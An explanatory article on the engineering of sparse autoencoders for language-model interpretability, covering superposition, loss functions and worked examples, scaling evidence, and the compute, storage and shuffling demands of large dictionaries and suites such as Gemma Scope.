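# Training sparse autoencoders on frontier models: the engineering problem

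## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why does a large model need millions of features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, called the *subject model*, as a sum of a few entries from a very long list of learned directions. Researchers train SAEs mostly on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable concept, so that someone can read a description like "French text, cookery" instead of thousands of unlabelled numbers. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts.

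### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are usually words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward block, which most papers call the MLP, works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, the *neurons*, switches some of them off, and maps the result back down. Both blocks add their output to a running vector called the *residual stream*, which the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

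An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. In two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, the residual stream holds 512 and 1,024 numbers per token, respectively. Anyone who has the weights can record these numbers exactly for any text, but interpreting them is hard.

### Superposition

Single neurons are mostly poor units for interpreting a language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less useful, because they have no special status. One could multiply the residual stream by any invertible matrix and reverse the change in the weights that follow, without changing the model's output.

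The usual explanation is *superposition*. This is the hypothesis that a network represents each concept (a *feature*) as a direction in activation space, and represents more features than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too. If most features are inactive most of the time, overlapping features are rarely active together, so there is little interference.

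In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers caution that these results come from small networks trained on synthetic data, and that it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. They also considered three definitions of "feature" without committing to one, though they leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron".

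Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular feature directions also produce polysemantic neurons if they don't line up with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues show another way polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron to represent four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron turns on only for feature A, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for either A or B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours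 the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. Anthropic had hoped to design models whose neurons would each represent a single feature, but this argument, and experiments that agreed with it, persuaded its researchers to decompose ordinary models after training instead.

Sparsity also makes it possible to recover the features. Shi and colleagues summarise theory showing that a purely linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a layer whose size grows almost as the square of the number active at once. Methods that exploit sparsity can work with a layer whose size is roughly proportional to that number, but they assume the feature directions are already known. Nobody knows them for a trained language model, so a program has to learn the directions and the readout together from recorded activations. This is generally called dictionary learning.

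### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE does dictionary learning with one hidden layer. Let x be an activation with d numbers, and let the SAE have n hidden units, called *latents*. The encoder computes how strongly each latent is active:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

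The encoder compares the activation with n templates, the rows of W_enc, by taking a dot product with each. The b terms are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most latents to zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and together the n columns form the *dictionary*, whose *width* is n. An ordinary autoencoder constrains its input by passing it through a narrow middle layer. An SAE's middle layer is usually far wider than its input, so the constraint is instead a limit on L0, the number of latents active on one token.

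There are three common ways of imposing that limit. The oldest pairs the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, with a penalty on the sum of the latents (an L1 penalty):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and λ sets how heavily the loss weights sparsity against that error. As written, the loss lets training shrink the penalty almost to zero without changing the reconstruction, by making every z small and every direction long. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing every direction at length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each z in the penalty by the length of its direction, which has the same effect. A second problem is harder to fix.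 The penalty depends on how *strong* a latent is as well as whether it is active, so it pushes every active latent below its proper value.

That shrinkage is one reason *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) switches to TopK, a rule from 2013 that keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

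JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind brought to SAEs in 2024, gives each latent its own learned threshold θ:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here a_i is the encoder's value for latent i before the rule applies. Latents above their thresholds keep their full value, as in TopK, but the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active latents. This number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the method uses an approximate one near each threshold.

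None of these rules finds the best sparse combination for a given activation, a problem that is NP-hard in its exact form. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary-learning algorithms but preferred the cruder SAE because it scales to very large datasets and because a more powerful method might find features that the subject model cannot use. An SAE's encoder is about as capable as a feed-forward block, so the subject model can plausibly detect any feature that the encoder can.

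### A worked example

In a small example, an activation has three numbers and the dictionary has six latents, two on each axis, pointing in opposite directions (the "antipodal pairs" arrangement from the toy models). The positive and negative directions stand for French text and computer code on the first axis, law and cookery on the second, and sarcasm and chemistry on the third. Each encoder row equals its latent's direction, and b_pre is zero.

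A token from a French recipe produces x = (3, −1, 0.2). The six dot products are 3 for French, −3 for code, −1 for law, 1 for cookery, 0.2 for sarcasm and −0.2 for chemistry. The rules then give:

| Rule | French | Cookery | Sarcasm | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | (3, −1, 0.2) | 0 |
| ReLU with L1, λ = 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0 | (2.8, −0.8, 0) | 0.12 |
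| TopK, k = 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | (3, −1, 0) | 0.04 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | (3, −1, 0) | 0.04 |

The other three latents are zero throughout. In the L1 row, the best value for French minimises (3 − z)² + 0.4z, which gives z = 2.8. The encoder produces this value with an offset of −0.2 on every latent. The total loss is 0.12 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 1.56, against 0.4 × 4.2 = 1.68 for the perfect reconstruction, so minimising the loss produces the slightly wrong reconstruction. The penalty removes the faint trace of sarcasm, as intended, but also lowers two latents by 0.2 when they should have kept their full values.

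TopK and JumpReLU give the same result here, but they wouldn't always. If the third number were 0.9 instead of 0.2, JumpReLU would keep all three latents, while TopK would drop one and have an error of 0.81.

All the rules fail on a French comment inside a computer program. If French is present at 3 and code at 1, the first number is 3 − 1 = 2, so the encoder outputs 2 for French and 0 for code. Three numbers can represent six concepts only if opposite concepts rarely occur together. A real SAE also starts without labels. Training finds directions that reconstruct the activations sparsely, and someone then has to read the text that activates each latent to work out what, if anything, it represents.

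### The first demonstrations, autumn 2023

Two groups showed within weeks of each other that this works on real language models. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them at small non-profit or academic groups, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of the two Pythia models. They scored latents automatically. A language model reads text samples that activate a latent, writes a description of it, and uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, latents from a dictionary only twice as wide as the activation scored well above single coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. By layer 4, one of those decompositions, independent component analysis, was about as good, and in the final layer the SAE had hardly any lead. Scores also varied widely between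 latents, and the first five in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

Their causal tests are more persuasive. In sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". The team could move the model's prediction towards "Vanessa" by overwriting latents with their values from a sentence about Vanessa. They needed to change fewer latents than principal components to get equally close. Deleting a latent that responds to apostrophes mainly lowered the model's probability for a following "s". The dictionaries in the name experiment learned from about 7 million activations, a tiny number by later standards.

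Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a simpler model in more depth, a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its feed-forward activations, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents closely. One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron in the model resembles it. To check whether ordinary latents were interpretable too, one author rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. One rater from inside the team is weak evidence on its own, but two automated tests also found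 the latents more interpretable than the neurons. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from that layer, and 94.5% with the widest dictionary.

They also found that what one latent covers in a small dictionary can be divided among several in a larger one, which they called *feature splitting*. With 512 latents, a single one covered base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096, there were three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that decodes to ordinary text, a distinction nobody on the team had thought to look for.

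The Anthropic team noted that a dictionary 100 times wider than a layer of 10,000 neurons would have a million latents. Each latent has 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, so the dictionary for that one layer would have about 20 billion parameters. Since many features are rare, training might also need a large share of the text used to train the subject model. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for general readers, described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science".

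### Why the dictionary has to grow

Templeton and colleagues tested that claim on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on Anthropic's research site in May 2024 and on arXiv two years later, describes three dictionaries with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. All three used ReLU activations and an L1 penalty, and were trained on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The team chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the feed-forward layer and so needs less compute, and the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

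The latents were far richer than those from the one-layer model. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers set this latent's activation to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Another latent responds to many kinds of programming errors, from misspelt variable names to division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose.

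The larger dictionaries split existing latents and also contained new ones. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is splitting again, and arguably only divides the same concept more finely. The larger dictionaries also had a cluster of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, with no counterpart in the smallest.

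To measure coverage, the team fed the model a phrase naming a concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described each latent, and a human judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough when asked, but the dictionary of 34 million latents had latents for about 60% of them.

Which concepts get in depends on how common they are. The researchers ran the same check on 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared the results with how often each name occurs in text resembling the SAE's training data. Frequent names nearly always had a latent and rare ones did not, with much the same cut-off in every category. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own latent was consistently a little below one divided by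 the number of latents still in use. That number falls short of the full width because many latents stop activating during training, a common failure in large SAEs. The paper's percentages give these rough values:

| Width | Share no longer active | Latents still in use | One divided by that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 token in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million |
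| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 token in 11.7 million |

A 32-fold increase in width thus reached concepts only about 11 times rarer. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of working latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. This is better evidence for a general rule than any of the thresholds alone. If the rule holds, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Training data should also grow in proportion, assuming a concept must appear some fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it.

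The evidence comes from only three dictionaries on one model, and the measurements are rough. The frequencies come from searching for a name with a space on either side, so the count for the metal "lead" also includes uses of the verb. The SAE's training text closely resembled Claude's, so the experiment doesn't show whether a concept must be common in the SAE's training text or in Claude's to get its own latent. A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

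OpenAI's results support the same conclusion with a different measurement. Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on a series of models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, fixing the number of active latents at 32. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and each doubling of width removed a smaller share of the error on a large model than on a small one. Error is an imperfect proxy for the number of concepts found, since, as the paper notes, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. Still, the results give no reason to expect that a width that suits a small model will be enough for a large one. Their largest dictionary, trained on GPT-4 itself, had 16 million latents, and OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*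 (2024), that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions.

The engineering problem is therefore to train a one-hidden-layer network with tens of millions of latents, and perhaps many more, on the activations of a model that takes a lot of computation to run. Training computation grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training tokens, and learning rare concepts requires more of both. At that size, the weights and the data don't fit on a single chip, and latents that stop activating waste much of the computation spent on training.

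## How much computation and memory does a large dictionary take?

The sizes of an SAE's encoder and decoder matrices determine most of the computation and memory it needs. With n latents and activations of d numbers, each matrix holds n × d numbers, so the SAE has about 2 × n × d parameters. The offsets add n + d more, which is negligible. Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, has 3,584 numbers per token in its residual stream, so a dictionary of 131,072 latents for one of its layers has 2 × 131,072 × 3,584 parameters, or about 940 million.

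Multiplying a vector by an n × d matrix takes nd multiplications and about as many additions, or 2nd FLOP. *Dense* training, which does the arithmetic for inactive latents too, needs six operations of this size per token. Two are the encoder and decoder steps that produce the reconstruction. The other four calculate how the loss would change with the decoder weights, the latents, the encoder weights and the offset b_pre. The total is 12nd FLOP per token. Language-model researchers use the same rule in a different form. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives training compute as about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The encoder and decoder matrices have 2nd parameters in total, so this also gives 12nd FLOP per token.

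A timing in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google DeepMind's large collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, gives a rough check on the 12nd rule. Processing one batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary of 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3s, an older generation of Google's AI chips. The paper puts this at 50.8% of the chips' peak speed. It doesn't specify whether the example refers to the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. If it does, the rule gives 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per batch. Eight TPUv3s can do at most about 4.4 × 10¹³ FLOP in 45 milliseconds, so the rule predicts 52% of peak speed.

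Collecting the activations also requires running the subject model, which takes about 2 FLOP per model parameter per token because there is no backward pass. For a subject model with N parameters, training the SAE takes more compute than this once the number of latents n exceeds N/6d, which is about 430,000 for Gemma 2 9B and 2.4 million for a model the size of GPT-3. The threshold is lower if the activations come from a middle layer, because the run can stop there. Most academic work uses small dictionaries, for which running the subject model can take more compute than training the SAE.

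### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the length of GPT-4's activation vectors, so the figures below are based on an assumed length of 12,288, as in GPT-3. The exact number of latents is assumed to be 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, because the other widths in the paper are powers of two.

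| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 × 16.8 million × 12,288 | 412 billion |
| Training memory | 412 billion × 16 bytes | 6.6 TB |
| Dense FLOP per token | 12 × 16.8 million × 12,288 | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| Dense FLOP in total | 2.5 × 10¹² × 40 billion | 9.9 × 10²² |

Each parameter takes 16 bytes because Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages in addition to the parameter and its gradient, and each of these four numbers takes four bytes. Storing the weights and gradients in two bytes each usually saves no memory, because the program then keeps a separate full-precision copy of the weights. Gao and colleagues also kept a smoothed average of the weights, which would add another 1.6 TB at full precision. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the 6.6 TB alone would fill 83 of them.

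The encoder's outputs also take up memory. Before TopK discards most of them, the encoder produces one value per latent for every token in the batch. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens in most of their experiments. With 16.8 million latents, that makes 2.2 trillion values, or 4.4 TB at two bytes each, if the program holds the whole batch at once. They report that these values account for much of the memory.

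For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule. A dense run of the GPT-4 dictionary, which covers a single layer, would thus take a little under a third of GPT-3's training compute. The dictionary has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3 and takes more compute per token, so its total is lower only because it trains on far fewer tokens.

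The total depends on the assumed activation size. With 8,192 numbers per activation, the dictionary would have 275 billion parameters and take 6.6 × 10²² FLOP to train. With 16,384, it would have 550 billion and take 1.3 × 10²³. Both FLOP figures include multiplications by zero, but OpenAI's software skipped most of these, which can cut the arithmetic by up to a factor of six.

A complete dictionary might still be far away. Anthropic's results suggest that capturing concepts that occur once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion latents. By the same arithmetic, a dictionary of that size would have about 25 trillion parameters at GPT-3's activation size, and training it densely on 40 billion tokens would take 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of latents, training would take 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over a thousand times GPT-3's training compute.

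### Why a suite costs so much more

A researcher who wants to follow a computation through a model needs a dictionary for every layer, and often for several sites within each layer. Nobody knows the best width or sparsity in advance, so a general-purpose suite includes several of each for every site, which multiplies the number of dictionaries to train.

Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. It also includes a few dictionaries for Gemma 2 27B and for the chat-tuned version of the 9B model. Lieberum and colleagues list the widths and token counts for each, with 4 billion training tokens for the narrowest dictionaries, 16 billion for those with a million latents and 8 billion for the rest. Applying the 2nd and 12nd rules to that list, with one sparsity level for each combination, gives:

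| Subject model | Combinations of layer, site and width | Parameters | Dense FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 163 | 47 billion | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma 2 9B | 259 | 168 billion | 8.8 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma 2 27B and chat-tuned 9B | 9 | 7 billion | 0.3 × 10²¹ |
| Total | 431 | 222 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |

Half of the total comes from 126 dictionaries of ordinary size, each with 131,072 latents, that cover every layer and site of the 9B model. Each takes less than a two-thousandth of the compute of the GPT-4 dictionary. The six dictionaries with a million latents account for another 30%.

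DeepMind trained each combination at several sparsity levels, so it released over 2,000 SAEs in all, an average of between four and five per combination. Counting all of them raises the estimate to about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP.

DeepMind published the total only as a percentage of the training compute of two language models. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts it at about 15% of the compute for Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute a larger model used to generate labels for Gemma's training. Google trained Gemma 2 9B, which has 9.2 billion parameters, on 8 trillion tokens. That takes 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of it is 6.6 × 10²². Both percentages therefore give about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the estimate from the matrix shapes accounts for roughly 85% of that. Test runs, discarded SAEs and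 the computation needed to run Gemma 2 could plausibly make up the rest.

The larger successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and involved training over 1 trillion parameters. The accompanying technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists 2,256 SAEs, covering three sites, two widths and two sparsity levels for each of the 188 layers across the five models. It also lists 1,504 single-layer transcoders (relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP's output from its input) and a second version of all of these for the chat-tuned models. The suite also includes extra widths at selected layers and some multi-layer dictionaries, whose parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers they cover.

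The "over 1 trillion" figure is probably conservative. By the 2nd rule, the 2,256 SAEs have about 1.04 trillion parameters if each combination of layer, site and width is counted once, and twice that if both sparsity levels are included. The first suite has 222 billion when each combination is counted once, which is consistent with DeepMind's description of "hundreds of billions". Counted the same way, the second suite is nearly five times as large.

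DeepMind has not published total compute or token counts for Gemma Scope 2. If it trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens, as it did for most SAEs in the original Gemma Scope, the 2,256 SAEs would have taken about 10²³ FLOP, not counting the transcoders or chat-tuned versions. That is one and a half times the compute used for all of the original suite.

Alibaba's Qwen Team has since released a comparable suite for its own open models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, with two SAEs per layer. The published widths imply 544 SAEs with about 250 billion parameters in total, close to the figure for the first Gemma Scope counted once. The team describes its training method but doesn't give the number of tokens or the compute. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a second Alibaba group (He, Wang and colleagues) trained a smaller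 suite for three Qwen3 models on 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs. They still call training a full suite "highly resource-intensive".

### The price of one dictionary today

A single research dictionary on an open model needs much less computation and memory than the GPT-4 example. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model, each trained on 500 million tokens with a single GPU. Each dictionary has about 1.1 billion parameters and needs 17 GB for training. The subject model takes another 16 GB, so both fit comfortably on one GPU. Compared with the GPT-4 dictionary, each has 128 times fewer latents, takes activations a third as long, and trains on 80 times fewer tokens. Multiplying these factors gives about 30,000 times less dense arithmetic.

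Several recent papers disclose the time they needed:

- Small dictionaries for method comparisons, with up to 65,000 latents and 50 million tokens, took about 13 minutes each on one H100 in *Aligned Training* (2026).
- *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports 30 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B in about 60 hours on two A800 GPUs, or 4 GPU-hours each, with about 500 million tokens per run.
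- One SAE on Qwen3-1.7B took 8.1 GPU-hours in *SAEPO* (2026), which uses it to guide further training of the language model.
- *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives about 12 hours on an H100 for an SAE trained on 1.5 billion tokens.
- The most expensive examples are in *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), with 116 hours of A100 time for an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B and 352 for one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

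In the last pair, the arithmetic is a poor guide to GPU-hours. Both SAEs were trained on the same 80 GB of text and had 64 times as many latents as the activation has numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has the shorter activations, so its SAE should have needed only a little over half as many FLOP per token, but it took three times as many GPU-hours. The paper gives no reason, but poor use of the hardware can easily outweigh a difference in dictionary size.

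*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on training a language model mostly on A100s, assumes a price of €2 per GPU-hour. That rate gives a rough cost of under €1 to about €700 for the examples above. Evaluation may cost more than training. In the benchmark study, training 16 SAEs on language models took about 84 H100-hours, while evaluating them at many points during training took 500 to 650.

Converting the large runs to money takes two more assumptions. *It's All Training* (2026) gives an H100's peak speed as 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Real jobs fall well short of that, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% of peak for Meta's Llama 3.1. At 40%, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. Gemma Scope's 6.5 × 10²² FLOP would then take about 46,000 GPU-hours, or €90,000 at the same rate. A dense run of the GPT-4 dictionary would take about 70,000 GPU-hours,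 or €140,000. Skipping zeros would reduce that to a sixth if it achieved the full theoretical saving. These figures are illustrations, not what the laboratories paid. DeepMind used its own chips, H100s often cost more than A100s, and the GPT-4 figure leaves out test runs and the cost of running GPT-4 itself. Even several times these amounts would be small next to the cost of training a frontier model.

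No laboratory appears to have published the compute used to train a dictionary for a closed model of 2025 or 2026. Outsiders can't easily estimate it, because the 12nd rule requires the activation size as well as the width and the number of training tokens, and laboratories rarely disclose the activation size of closed models. The best public evidence on compute is still OpenAI's width and token count and DeepMind's two percentages, all from 2024.

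## How are the activations stored, shuffled and delivered to the training job?

A token of text is a single integer and takes two to four bytes on disk. Its activation is far bulkier. At one site of Gemma 2 9B the activation has 3,584 numbers, and DeepMind stored each number in four bytes, so one token becomes 14,336 bytes. DeepMind trained most of its dictionaries on 8 billion tokens, which would fit on a phone as text. As activations, they take 8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes, or 115 TB, for a single site. Lieberum and colleagues give the figure as about 100 TiB. (A tebibyte, or TiB, is 10% larger than a terabyte, so the exact product is 104 TiB. A pebibyte, or PiB, is 1,024 TiB.)

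A suite needs roughly that much storage for every site. Gemma 2 9B has 126 sites, three in each of its 42 layers, and the 2B model has 78. If every site had activation vectors as long as the residual stream's, the two models together would need about 18 PiB. Lieberum and colleagues report about 17 PiB. Longer training runs for the widest dictionaries, some data from the 27B model and a generous reserve of extra tokens brought the total for Gemma Scope to about 20 PiB.

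For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes (PB), roughly five times as much. It hasn't published the number of tokens, but if it again kept activations for 8 billion tokens per site at four bytes a number, the SAEs and single-layer transcoders for the five Gemma 3 models would need about 83 PB. Data from the chat-tuned models and another reserve could plausibly account for the rest.

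### Storing activations or regenerating them

The alternative is to run the subject model during SAE training, use each activation once and throw it away. This takes very little disk space, but the subject model has to run again for every later experiment. For dictionaries of ordinary size, running the subject model takes more computation than training the SAE. For example, running all of Gemma 2 9B takes about 3.3 times as much arithmetic as training an SAE with 131,072 latents on one of its sites.

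Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind stored their activations. They calculate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and they expect this to hold in general, although the exact ratio depends on the model and infrastructure. Storage also let them vary sparsity separately from other settings and retrain a dictionary whenever they wanted.

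DeepMind doesn't show the calculation behind the ten-to-one ratio, and a rough estimate suggests that on rented hardware, storing the activations costs more than rerunning the model. One pass of Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs about €200 at 40% of an H100's peak speed and €2 per GPU-hour. Ten days of storage would cost a tenth as much only if the price were about €0.55 per terabyte per month. Large cloud providers charge roughly €20 for standard storage, which makes ten days nearly four times as expensive as the rerun. A single rerun also produces the activations for every layer, while this storage estimate covers only one site. The ratio may still hold for DeepMind, because it uses its own disks, which probably cost it much less, and its software may have generated activations far less efficiently than this estimate assumes.

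Lieberum and colleagues name three conditions that favour regeneration: a hard limit on disk space, disks too slow to keep up with training, and settings that researchers know in advance. Lack of disk space is the usual reason in open-source software. *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, a post introducing a widely used code repository, says its developers lacked space to store the activations for their whole dataset. Their program fills a buffer with tokens from a few thousand stretches of text, draws from it at random until it is half empty, then refills it from new text.

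EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made the same choice so that its Sparsify library would work with very large models and datasets. The project's description, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, acknowledges that trying several settings on the same model takes longer because the program recomputes the activations each time.

Training many dictionaries during the same pass can reduce the waste. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) simultaneously trained the SAEs for all the layers it studied, so each run of the subject model supplied activations to all of them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open-source library for dictionaries that span several layers, which can either regenerate activations or store them. It recommends regeneration when disk space is short and storage when training will reuse the same activations several times. Many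 machines can generate the stored data independently, so reuse soon makes up for the initial work.

### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Each training batch should resemble a random sample of the whole dataset, but the subject model produces activations one document at a time. *Llama Scope* (2024), a suite of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, notes that activations from the same document are highly correlated, and it truncates documents to 1,024 tokens. At that length, an unshuffled batch of 4,096 tokens could come from as few as four documents, and each training step would pull the dictionary towards the topics of those four.

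Jane Street's *how to shuffle a big dataset*, a post on the trading firm's technology blog, gives an extreme example of training on unshuffled data. A program learning to tell cats from dogs is given 50,000 cats followed by 50,000 dogs. It first learns that everything is a cat, then that everything is a dog, and loses most of the finer distinctions.

Shuffling is easy if the data fit in memory. When Anthropic's data no longer did, the team first wrote a quick solution that they knew wouldn't scale well, according to *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). The program generated one random order for the entire dataset and divided the output among K jobs. Every job read all the data, picked out the items in its share and wrote them out. This took hours at first, and later days.

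The total amount read is K times the size of the dataset. If each job has to hold its share in memory, K is the size of the dataset divided by the memory per job, so the amount read grows with the square of the dataset size. Anthropic says its training data had reached 100 TB by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*. With 100 GB of memory per job, the figure it uses to illustrate its later method, 1,000 jobs would each read 100 TB, for a total of 100 PB.

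The replacement breaks the shuffle into smaller ones:

1. Each of N jobs reads a different 1/N of the data, shuffles it in memory and writes it out as K files of equal size.
2. The first files from all the jobs form one group, the second files form another, and so on. Each group contains the items for one stretch of the final order, but they still need shuffling among themselves.
3. If a group fits in memory, one job loads it and shuffles it. If it doesn't, the program repeats the first two steps on that group.

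In Anthropic's example, each job holds 100 GB and writes a hundred files of 1 GB, so every pass makes the groups a hundred times smaller. For 100 TB, the passes work out as follows:

| Pass | Data at the start | Data at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One unshuffled set of 100 TB | 100 groups of 1 TB |
| 2 | 100 groups of 1 TB | 10,000 groups of 10 GB |
| 3 | 10,000 groups of 10 GB | The same groups, each fully shuffled |

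The program reads the whole dataset once per pass, for a total of 300 TB, over 300 times less than with the first method. It also writes 300 TB instead of 100 TB, but this increase is much smaller than the reduction in reading. A fourth pass would extend the capacity to 100 PB, nearly enough for everything that DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2. The Anthropic team describes its method as neither novel nor the fastest possible, but writes that it has "stopped thinking about shuffling" since adopting it.

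The method extends a two-pass shuffle from Jane Street's post. The original program sends each item to a randomly chosen pile, then shuffles each pile in memory. This is equivalent to sorting the items by random decimal numbers. The choice of pile determines the first few digits and the shuffle within the pile determines the rest, so every final order is equally likely. Anthropic's version differs slightly because each job divides its data into files of exactly equal size. With items of 1 KB, every job contributes exactly a million items to each group, whereas in a truly random order the number would typically vary by about a thousand. This difference seems unlikely to affect training.

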